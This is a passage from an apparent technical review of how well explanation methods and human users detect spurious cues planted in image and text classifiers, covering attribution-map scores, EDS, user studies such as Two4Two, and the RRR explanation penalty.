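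So a bright tag on a map is weak evidence that the model uses the tag. Adebayo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about false positives, though they don't subtract one score from the other. Perhaps gradient methods highlight a small block of text with sharp edges regardless of what the network does with it.

#### Stripes and blur

The cue matters more than the method. These are the known-signal scores for hand X-rays:

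| Method | Tag | Stripes | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

No method scored above 0.35 for the blur on the knee X-rays or the dog images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution maps can confirm a model's reliance on a visible cue but not on one that a person could easily overlook.

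The blur result calls for caution because the paper reports conflicting scores for it. The newer table gives scores of about 0.2, but an appendix table gives 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92 for the four methods. The appendix table uses an older name for what seems to be the same measure, as does the table that the stripe figures come from. The older and newer tables roughly match for the tag, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ for the blur. The main finding on non-visible cues therefore depends on which blur table is right.

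The other reason is that the blur differs from the tag in more than visibility. It covers the whole background and removes edges instead of adding them. A map that highlighted only part of the blurred region would score badly for the same reason that SmoothGrad-Squared did on birds and dogs. Testing a small, faint tag and a large, obvious background would help to separate the effect of size from that of visibility.

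The finding has some independent support. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou and colleagues tested several attribution methods on visible and non-visible cues, using a procedure that controls which features a model depends on. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Zhou's group also found the methods ineffective for non-visible cues.

#### Concepts and training examples

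TCAV, which tests a model for a concept chosen by the user, produced fewer false alarms. On hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues tested it with six anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and with the cues themselves. It detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it did not falsely indicate that normal models used any of them. When the team looked only at the anatomical concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between the scores of spurious and normal models for any cue, though such a test can miss a real difference.

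Influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction, also responded to a known cue. When the test image contained the cue, a spurious model's top-ranked training images contained it more often. But a common quality measure for these rankings, the share of top-ranked images from the test image's class, rose for spurious models. This makes sense because the cue appears in only one class and gives its images a shared feature. Anyone relying on that measure would trust the spurious model more than the normal one.

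### Why knowing the cue in advance changes the answer

Every success in the 2022 study depended on a choice that someone who already suspected the cue would make. With an attribution map, the user had to pick an image containing the tag and explain the class associated with it. With TCAV, the user had to supply pictures of the tag. With influence functions, the user had to start from a tagged test image and notice that the top-ranked training images also had tags.

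The cause-for-concern measure is meant to test explanations without this knowledge. For the tag, Guided Backprop scored between 0.64 and 0.75, so its maps of clean images look much the same whether or not the model relies on the tag. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues also count this as a failure, but their own rule of thumb treats an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as only weak similarity, so those maps did differ between spurious and normal models.

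The difference may not warn anyone, because two normal models trained from different random starting weights would also produce somewhat different maps. Without knowing how much those maps differ, one can't tell whether a score of 0.37 reflects the tag or ordinary variation between training runs.

An attribution map distributes weight over the pixels of one image, so a map of an X-ray without a tag can't highlight a tag and can at best look unusual.

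The measure also treats not knowing about the cue as the same as having no image that contains it. In the training data, every pre-puberty X-ray had a tag. Someone who had never thought about hospital tags but looked through maps of ordinary held-out images would come across tagged ones without choosing them. False alarms would then be the obstacle, because maps of a normal model also tend to highlight the tag. To find out whether the model relied on the tag, that person would have to paste it onto other images and see whether the predictions changed. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study on whether people notice a cue nobody has told them about.

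Automatic concept discovery could in principle remove the need to guess which concepts to test. A method called ACE cuts images into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts for TCAV. It can find a tag only if the segmentation separates the tag from the rest of the image. Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms, which separated the tag in 25% of the images they tested and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

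### Explainer Divergence Scores

Explanations of clean images could still contain traces of a cue that are invisible to people. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this by using a classifier instead of people to look for the traces. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models from different starting weights. They trained a classifier to predict which kind of model an explanation came from, using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The EDS is the classifier's test accuracy, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

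The score has a basis in information theory. Measured in bits, the loss of the best possible classifier is:

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}$$

$D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of spurious models and those of normal models. It is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. Real classifiers were usually too far from ideal for their loss to estimate $D_{JS}$ well, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. Accuracy means the same thing for heat maps, concepts and training examples, whereas the 2022 measures use a different kind of similarity for each. The 100 normal models also provide the missing baseline for ordinary variation between training runs.

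The cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. On dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes, heat maps from Integrated Gradients scored 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise. On 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered three-dimensional objects, they scored between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three cues. Rankings of influential training examples scored from 0.80 to 0.89 on dSprites and from 0.68 to 0.87 on 3dshapes. Concept extraction scored worst, between 0.57 and 0.74.

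Cardozo and colleagues also exposed a weakness in SSIM scoring. They made artificial heat maps of pure noise, which scored 0.51 on EDS, about the expected score for noise. The same maps scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, although random noise had scored almost zero in the 2020 experiment. The constants in SSIM may be responsible. By convention, $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible pixel values. If $L$ is 1, the SSIM between a flat patch of value 1 and a flat patch of value 0 is about 0.0001. If the software sets $L$ to 255, $C_1$ is about 6.5 and the SSIM for the same patches is $6.5/7.5 \approx 0.87$. Whatever the cause, SSIM scores from different papers are not comparable unless both papers also scored noise.

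EDS refutes the idea that explanations of clean images contain no trace of the cue, but it does not refute the finding that explanations fail when the cue is unknown. Each classifier was trained on 140 models labeled by whether they relied on the cue in question, so the cue was effectively known. An engineer who receives a single suspicious model has no such labeled set. A fairer test of unknown cues would train the classifier on models that rely on stripes and noise, then test it on models that rely on the square.

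It is also unclear what the classifier detected. Cardozo and colleagues built an ideal heat map that highlights the cue when the model uses it and the shape otherwise. On clean images from classes that never had the cue, this ideal map scored 0.49, because it looks the same for both kinds of model. Real heat maps of such images scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on 3dshapes. The classifier must have found some side effect of training on altered data, and the team suggests that learning the cue changes how a network extracts features even in unrelated classes. They note that people often can't perceive this information. An engineer could use such a detector to learn that a model has a problem, but not to identify the cue, such as a square in the corner, that causes it.

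### When the mask describes the data and not the model

All mask-based scores share a weakness. A mask marks where the researchers put the cue, but the model may use only part of the cue or use other pixels to help read it. The usual adoption checks don't rule out either possibility.

Suppressor variables are the clearest example of the second. A suppressor has no statistical relationship with the label, but it helps a model to remove noise from a feature that does. Suppose the label depends on a signal $s$, and a model receives two inputs:

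$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Here $n$ is noise unrelated to the label. The input $x_2$ is useless alone, but the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly. Its gradient is $1$ for $x_1$ and $-1$ for $x_2$, so a gradient map gives both inputs the same magnitude. In a photograph, a patch of background could serve as $x_2$ by showing how bright the lighting is.

Researchers disagree about whether that map is right. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label or linked to it by construction. Weight on $x_2$ is then a false positive, although it is correct by the definition of faithfulness because changing $x_2$ changes the output. Clark and colleagues argue that people who use explanations expect them to point to features related to the label, and they regard tests of faithfulness as potentially circular.

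Their benchmark consists of 64×64 images that contain a T-shaped or L-shaped block figure on a noisy background. In the simplest version, the figure's shape and position give the label. One set of backgrounds is white noise, in which each pixel is independent of its neighbours. Another is the same noise after heavy blurring, so that a pixel beside the figure carries information about the noise underneath the figure. The blurring thus creates suppressors. Clark and colleagues ran sixteen explanation methods on three types of model, all with at least 80% test accuracy. One of their scores is the share of a map's total weight that falls on the set $F^+$ of pixels belonging to the figures:

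$$\mathrm{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F^+} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

One reason for choosing this score is that a model might use only some of the figure's pixels. A map that highlights half of the figure and nothing else still scores 1.

Most methods scored worse on the blurred backgrounds than on white noise. In two of the four tasks with blurred backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which detects edges without using the model, beat nearly all the methods. Different types of model produced very different maps even when their accuracy was similar.

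The edge filter had an advantage here because, after heavy blurring, only the figure has fairly sharp edges. Clark and colleagues urge caution about the task in which the figures move and rotate, where they stand out unusually clearly. Still, the result fits the false alarms of 2022. A map can match a mask closely because of what the image looks like, so its score should be compared with scores from an edge filter or a normal model.

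The methods may have scored lower on blurred backgrounds because they made more mistakes, or because the models really used the neighbouring pixels and the maps showed it. The benchmark counts both as errors, but for finding a model's wrong reasons, a method that reveals a real dependence on the background is better than one that hides it. The original Decoy MNIST largely avoids this problem because the black pixels around the square contain no noise to subtract. A hospital tag on an X-ray may not, if a network reads the tag by its contrast with the surrounding tissue.

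#### Changing the model and keeping the mask

One way to relate a mask score to the model's behavior is to track both during training. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) gradually train a clean model to respond to a backdoor, a small trigger pattern that makes it predict a chosen class. They save the model at intervals and record, for each version, the probability of the chosen class and the share of the trigger that falls within the top 10% of pixels in the explanation map. If the map is faithful, the two should rise together. In their example, the correlation was 0.979 for the input gradient and 0.607 for LIME.

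An edge filter would fail this test, because its map of an image stays the same however the model changes. But the correlation does not measure how much of the trigger a method covers. If a method's coverage of the trigger rose from 1% to 5% in perfect step with the model's behaviour, the correlation would be 1, even though nobody looking at the map would notice the trigger.

He and colleagues developed the test because of problems with a popular alternative that needs no mask. The alternative deletes the features that a method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. In one example, a model rated a piece of computer code as vulnerable. Deleting the 20% of words ranked highest by the input gradient or Integrated Gradients lowered the model's score by about 72%, less than the 88% drop from deleting a random 20%. Code with a fifth of its words missing is unlike anything in the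 training data, so the drop in score reveals little about which words the model had used.

### Removing the shortcuts instead

In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) try to remove every shortcut from a dataset rather than plant one, so that a model can be accurate only by reasoning as intended. Each example is a grid of coloured shapes with a question, such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. The shortcut-free data also includes red squares in other places, so a model that counts all of them gets the wrong answer. If a question has several conditions, the generator adds objects that satisfy all but one of them, which catches models that skip a condition.

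They also trained a twin with the same architecture on data where every red square is in the right place, so that counting all the red squares works. The twin scored 100% on its own kind of data but 49% on the shortcut-free data. It scored 8% on the shortcut-free questions that specified both colour and shape and had two reference objects, but still scored 100% on questions with no spatial condition. These results are unusually precise evidence that the twin adopted the shortcut, because they show that it skips the step of checking where objects are.

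A good explanation method should give clearly different results for the intended model and the shortcut model. Belsare and colleagues tested explanation methods for models that combine images and text. Like IMA, their score measures the share of a map's weight that falls on the relevant objects. MultiViz, a gradient-based method, scored about 0.44 for both models. MultiSHAP, which estimates how pairs of words and image regions jointly affect the output, scored 0.616 for the intended model and 0.689 for the shortcut model.

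Belsare and colleagues interpret the MultiSHAP result as showing that the method favours shortcut models, but the difference in images may explain it instead. They found that MultiSHAP highlights every object that matches the colour and shape in the question, wherever it is. The shortcut-free images contain matching objects in the wrong places, whereas the twin's training images don't. If each model's score comes from its own kind of image, MultiSHAP would score higher for the twin even if it couldn't distinguish the two models. That would still be a failure of the method, but it wouldn't show that MultiSHAP favours shortcut models.

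EMAP estimates, as a single number, how much a model's predictions depend on combining image and text. It attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to this interaction, which Belsare and colleagues call a hallucination. That seems too harsh, since even a model that counts all the red squares has to match the word "red" to the picture. Their stronger evidence against EMAP is that its estimate for the intended model fell from 0.821 on questions with one reference object to 0.673 on questions with three, even though the latter require the model to combine more words with more objects.

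Belsare and colleagues list four families of shortcut and design the data to defeat them, but a network could find one that isn't on the list. High accuracy on the shortcut-free data shows that a model takes the blue circle into account. It doesn't determine how a map should divide its weight between the circle and the squares, so there is still no single correct map to score against.

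## Studies of whether people find the cue

A high score against a mask shows that an explanation puts its weight where the researchers planted the cue, but not that a person looking at the explanation would find the fault. The person has to notice the highlighted region, recognise what is in it, decide that it is irrelevant to the task, and then distrust the model enough to reject it. Computing the score involves none of these steps because the mask already marks the cue. Some traces of a cue, like those that Cardozo and colleagues' classifiers picked up, may not even be visible to people.

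### What researchers ask participants to do

Idahl and colleagues describe the tasks that researchers have used to test explanations on people. Three of them suit decoys:

- Participants see predictions and explanations from one faulty model, say whether they would trust it, and try to name what is wrong. In the control condition, they see only the predictions.
- Participants compare two models with similar validation accuracy, only one of which has the fault, and choose the one they prefer.
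- Participants mark what looks wrong in the explanations or suggest features to remove. The researchers then retrain the model and measure how much its test accuracy improves.

These tasks measure different things. Someone choosing between two models will be right half the time by guessing, and someone repairing a model may improve it by deleting anything suspicious, without knowing which deletion mattered. Ratings have a different problem. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, so someone who found the cue and didn't mind it can still rate the model highly.

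In an early study with encouraging results, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) showed 27 graduate students the predictions of their wolf-and-husky classifier. After seeing only the predictions, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing explanations for the same images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But no comparison group saw the images twice without explanations, so part of the improvement may come from the second viewing.

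### Quality testers for a dog classifier

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list and asked them to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The participants saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, each with the model's prediction and an attribution map. They then rated whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

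The cue-reliant model had learned ten breeds from pictures in which each breed had its own background. Beagles stood in a canyon, for example, and pugs on a highway. Participants also rated a normal model and models with more obvious faults, such as one trained on random labels. These are the median ratings:

| Attribution method | Normal model | Cue-reliant model |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 4 | 2 |
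| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues describe the participants as uncertain. Ratings of the cue-reliant model varied widely, and some participants would have sold it. With each method, most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. They had noticed something odd, but they didn't reject this model as firmly as they rejected the others. The model trained on random labels got median ratings of 1 or 2 with every method.

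The reasons participants gave help to explain this. They judged the other faulty models mainly by their predictions, where a mistake such as calling a pug a beagle is easy to spot. The cue-reliant model was presumably right about most of the pictures, because they had the same backgrounds as in training. Participants would therefore have had few wrong predictions to alert them, and this is the situation in which explanations are supposed to help. Most people can check the labels of dog pictures themselves, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predictions in tasks where they can't.

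"Uncertain" seems too harsh for the input gradient and SmoothGrad, because the median rating fell by two points. But the maps may not have caused the drop. No group rated the models without maps, and a beagle pasted into a canyon looks strange even without a map. Sixt and colleagues similarly object that the artificial look of another dataset of pasted objects makes people suspect the background. Integrated Gradients didn't help. With its maps, participants rated the cue-reliant model slightly higher on average (3.05) than the normal one (2.81).

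### Warning people about the cue

Adebayo and colleagues added the missing control in a 2022 study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, rankings of influential training examples, or, in the control condition, only predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, using the same five-point scale. The table gives the medians.

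| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Cue-reliant, not warned | Normal, warned | Cue-reliant, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning or an explanation, people gave both models a median rating of 4. Each type of explanation lowered the unwarned group's median for the cue-reliant model to 3, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues don't count it as a rejection. Influence functions also lowered the rating of the normal model, so they made people warier of both models without helping them tell the two apart.

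Among the people who were warned, only those using TCAV rejected the cue-reliant model, with a median of 2 compared with 4 in the control condition. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV was the only effective method, and only for visible cues that users already knew about. This makes sense because someone who suspects a hospital tag can look up the TCAV score for "tag" instead of interpreting a heat map.

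The advantage of TCAV over SmoothGrad is less secure than this suggests. In the warned group, SmoothGrad users rated the normal model 4 and the cue-reliant one 3, while TCAV users rated them 3 and 2. The gap is one point with both methods, so TCAV users may just have been stricter with both models. The medians also look noisy, since warned participants with no explanation rated the cue-reliant model above the normal one for no obvious reason. The weak result for people without a warning is easier to believe, because it fits the 2020 study and the finding that maps of clean images rarely give anyone a reason to suspect a tag.

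### Two4Two

Sixt and colleagues asked people which features a model used, rather than whether they would deploy it. This requires images in which researchers control every feature and participants have no prior opinions about what should matter. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) mention an earlier study with photographs in which some participants began reasoning about horse-riding equipment, so their answers reflected what they knew about horses as well as what the explanations showed.

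Two4Two is a program that generates pictures of two kinds of abstract animal, each made of eight blocks. One pair of legs is shifted along the spine, inwards in Peeky and outwards in Stretchy. Researchers can separately vary the animal's colour, the background colour, the shape of the blocks and the animal's posture, and make any of them depend on the class.

Sixt and colleagues measured the animals' leg position on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 0.48 and 0.52, Stretchies and Peekies were equally likely, so leg position gave no information about the class. In that range they made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a model could improve its predictions by learning colour. Block shape varied with leg position only where the legs already determined the class, so it gave no additional information. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

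They then changed one attribute at a time to check whether the model had adopted the colour cue. Changing the leg position flipped 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. Changes in colour moved the model's output in a consistent direction, while changes in the background moved it at random. The model had therefore adopted the colour cue, but the cue had only a minor influence, which makes this a harder test than one where the model follows a tag nearly every time.

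#### Three kinds of explanation

The baseline used no explanation method. It showed people 50 images in five columns, sorted by the model's output from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy, and left them to look for patterns.

A second group saw counterfactuals, images altered so that the model's output changes. The model was an invertible network, which turns an image $x$ into features $z = \varphi(x)$ and can also turn features back into an image. Its output is linear in those features, $f(x) = w^\top z + b$, so moving the features along $w$ and converting them back gives an image with a different score:

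$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad f(\tilde{x}) - f(x) = \alpha\, w^\top w$$

A row of such images with increasing $\alpha$ shows one animal gradually turning from Peeky into Stretchy. If the model relies on colour, the colour should change along the row.

A third group saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network's activations. Each concept came as a set of example images with the corresponding regions highlighted.

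Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 240 people with academic degrees through the online study platform Prolific. Participants watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. After removing people whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstanding, they analysed 192 responses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

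| Attribute (correct answer) | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the baseline overall. Sixt and colleagues take this as a warning that sophisticated methods may add little to looking at a model's outputs. But counterfactuals beat the baseline by 23 points on colour, which is the closest thing here to a decoy. People in the counterfactual group were also more likely to wrongly call the background relevant (about 21%, compared with 4% of the baseline group), because the background shifted slightly in the altered images and some people noticed.

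Both differences are statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, but Sixt and colleagues had not planned the comparisons by attribute. They also removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group and 9 of the 80 in the baseline group. If the people they removed were the most confused, the removals make the counterfactuals look slightly better than they are.

In two studies, just under half of participants found a subtle cue without any explanation. In a pilot by Schuessler and colleagues with 30 people, 43% found a planted colour cue and 47% found a planted rotation cue from predictions alone. In a preliminary study by Sixt and colleagues, 49% found the colour cue. So if half the participants in a study find a cue when given explanations, that doesn't show that the explanations helped.

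#### Why participants went wrong

Many participants expected a relevant feature to match the class every time. One wrote that there were blue animals of both kinds, so colour couldn't matter. Across all three groups, most people who reasoned this way missed the colour cue. People who thought in terms of likelihood, noting that a Peeky was *more often* blue, handled the exceptions better. Both kinds of reasoner would find it easier to spot total reliance on a cue.

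The concept group scored well below the 50% expected by chance. Many participants in this group expected the explanation to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, but the highlighted regions often covered the whole animal. This could mean that the animal's colour, shape or posture mattered, the same ambiguity as on ColorMNIST.

Differences between the concepts may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2022 study, in which the concept method TCAV did best. TCAV tests concepts that a person has chosen and named, whereas participants in the Two4Two study had to work out for themselves what each concept was. Those concepts were also only weakly related to the model's output, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.34 even for the five that Sixt and colleagues selected as most closely related. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of extracting concepts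 than against using concepts in general.

### Explanations that make people worse at finding faults

The concept group's score suggests that a bad explanation can do harm, and other experiments support this. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions, including one with a model biased on pictures of huskies and wolves. One condition gave people uninformative explanations, to test whether any explanation would help by making them pay more attention. These explanations made participants worse at predicting the classifier's decisions.

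Even accurate information can mislead people. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted Black men would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. They wrote this rule themselves, so the model certainly used it. The model was 93.7% accurate because most candidates pass, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

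Eighty-three online participants each saw eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. Everything on the screen was true, but none of it revealed which features the model used. Participants in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two, and rated their trust in it at 25.3 on average, compared with 16.8 in the first group. Nobody worked out the rule, though 12 of 28 people in the first group mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the groups with more information.

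This experiment shows a risk for studies that rely on ratings: people may trust a model more because its explanation is detailed, even if the detail has nothing to do with the model's reasons. However, the groups were small, and the differences in perceived gender bias and overall bias were not statistically significant. The experiment also didn't test attribution maps, because a faithful map would have highlighted race and gender.

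### The selection problem

The results of all these studies depend on which images or sentences participants see. Idahl and colleagues point out that most researchers either plant a bug that affects every instance or show participants only the affected ones. An engineer looking for an unknown cue can't limit the search to affected instances in this way.

Their own decoy, the word "movie" in film reviews, shows how much this matters. In their examples, the explanations of sentences that contain "movie" make the bug easy to notice, while those of other sentences give no sign of it. The word appears in less than 3.3% of the data. If someone looks at 20 explanations chosen at random, the chance that at least one involves the cue is at most:

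$$1 - (1 - 0.033)^{20} \approx 0.49$$

So about half of such reviewers would have no opportunity to find the decoy, however good the explanations were. A reviewer who sees "movie" highlighted only once may dismiss it as a fluke, and the chance of seeing it highlighted two or more times is only about 14%. A reviewer would need to read about 90 explanations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

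A study that shows only affected instances therefore overstates how useful explanations are in practice. If 80% of participants recognise the cue when they see it, the success rate with 20 random explanations would fall to about $0.49 \times 0.8 \approx 39\%$, even assuming one example is enough.

The problem is much smaller for common cues. In the 2020 study of dog breeds, every training picture had a telltale background, so any selection would have included the cue. If a tag marks one of ten equally common classes, a random sample of 20 images has about an 88% chance of including it. The results of studies with common cues don't apply to rare ones, and Idahl and colleagues think that real bugs of this kind often affect only a small minority of instances.

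Better selection of the explanations people see could help them find the cue. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed an algorithm that picks a small set of instances covering the features that matter most across the dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar attribution maps so that a person can inspect one example from each group, an approach Idahl and colleagues consider promising. A fair test of this approach would show participants a fixed number of explanations, chosen by the selection method without access to the mask.

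### Order effects when people correct explanations

The order in which people see explanations might also change their judgements, especially when they correct a model's explanations over successive sessions. Psychologists call this an order effect. Earlier studies disagreed about whether it happens with explanations. In 2020, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found no order effect on trust, though correcting a model lowered people's trust in it. In 2021, Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's mistakes first came to distrust it, while those who saw its successes first relied on it too much.

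Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues tested this in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), with larger samples and a task closer to real correction. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box supposedly marking the region that led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The classifier didn't exist, so the team could decide when it appeared to make mistakes.

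In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 images, of which 60% had a correct box. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The order made almost no difference to the quality of the corrections. On average, participants' boxes covered 75% or 76% of the true face region in all three groups.

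The order in which people saw the model's mistakes slightly affected how closely they followed its wrong boxes on difficult images. Participants' final boxes overlapped with the model's wrong ones by 19% in the group that saw most of the mistakes early and by 24% in the other two groups. Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small effect of first impressions. Participants' stated trust in the model did not differ between the groups.

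In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone, and the groups agreed with the model almost equally in it (63%, 62% and 61%). Perhaps people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for this kind of correction.

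That conclusion applies to people who already know what a correct explanation looks like. Everyone in these experiments knew that the box belonged on the face. Someone looking for an unknown decoy has no such standard, so first impressions might matter more. The results are more directly useful as a measure of how accurate human feedback is. Schramowski and colleagues assumed perfect feedback in their correction experiment, but participants here, who knew what to look for, drew boxes that covered 88% of the true region on easy images and only 62% on difficult ones.

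## Controlled tests of correction with explanation-based regularisers

Most explanation-based regularisers follow the pattern of the one Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017. Later papers call its loss function RRR, for "right for the right reasons".

### The RRR loss

For training images $n$, pixels $d$ and classes $k$, the loss is:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_n\sum_d \Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

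The "right answers" term is the usual cross-entropy, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the network's predicted probability for that class. The term is small when the correct classes get high probabilities. Weight decay discourages large weights $\theta_i$, whatever the network uses them for.

The "right reasons" term is the explanation penalty. The rationale mask $A$ is 1 at each irrelevant pixel and 0 elsewhere, so the term penalises only gradients at irrelevant pixels. The constant $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty.

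In Decoy MNIST, an image of a 7 might have a grey square in the top left corner. Its mask has 784 entries, of which the 16 covering the square are 1. If the derivative at each of those 16 pixels is 0.01, the squared derivatives add up to 0.0016. With $\lambda_1 = 1000$, the value that Ross and colleagues mostly used, the penalty for this image is 1.6. A network that gives each digit a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, so the two terms are of similar size. If a change in the weights halves the 16 derivatives, the penalty drops to 0.4. The penalty doesn't apply to the strokes of the 7, so the network can lower the total loss by relying on them instead of the square.

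The penalty uses log probabilities because they worked best in practice. The two-class case suggests why. Let $p$ be the probability of one class and $z$ the score that a logistic function turns into $p$. Then:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\bigl[\log p + \log(1-p)\bigr] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

At $p = 0.99$, the gradient of the probability is about 1% of the slope of $z$, while the gradient of the summed logs is 98% of it. A penalty on the probability's gradient would therefore almost disappear for an image whose square had made the network confident. The penalty on the gradient of the summed logs disappears at $p = 0.5$, where the network is undecided.

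Ross and colleagues decided against also rewarding large gradients on the digit, because gradients on relevant pixels should often be small and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Accuracy on Decoy MNIST recovered from 55% to about 96% with every square masked. The uncorrected network had the same weight decay, so the explanation penalty must account for the difference.

A penalty can also lead a network to a rule it would not otherwise learn. On the five-by-five images, the network switched from the corner rule to the top-row rule when Ross and colleagues penalised gradients at the corners. Over a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of masks, it used a mixture of the two.

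### Finding other models without annotations

The RRR penalty needs someone to mark the cue. Ross and colleagues also proposed a method for people who don't know what to mark, called find-another-explanation. It works as follows:

1. Train a network with an empty mask.
2. Compute its input gradients for every training image, and mark each pixel whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one.
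3. Train a new network with that mask, so that it has to rely on something else.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the mask and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

This produces a series of models that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert chooses among them. The 67% cutoff typically marked 2–5% of the gradient components. On an MNIST image that would be 16 to 39 pixels, just enough to cover the decoy square.

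On the five-by-five images, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing because both rules were now penalised. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy of a network trained on plain MNIST, although no annotations marked the squares. On Iris-Cancer, later networks relied less on the Iris features and did better on test examples without them.

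These results are impressive, but they depend on the first network relying heavily on the cue. If the first network had used the digit, the method would have penalised use of the digit and pushed the second network towards the square. Something like this may have happened in the last round on Decoy MNIST, when the network went back to using the squares in some cases.

Someone also has to choose the right model from the series. Ross and colleagues could identify the best one because they had test data in which the cue no longer predicted the label. On Iris-Cancer, the better networks had lower training accuracy, so an engineer choosing by accuracy on the original data would have kept the first network. Without such test data, an expert would have to choose by looking at the explanations, and the user studies give little reason to assume that people do this reliably.

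### Other penalties, and corrected examples instead of a penalty

Later methods mostly keep the structure of the RRR loss but replace the input gradient with another explanation.

CDEP, from Rieger and colleagues, uses contextual decomposition. This splits the network's output scores $g(x)$ into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else:

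$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

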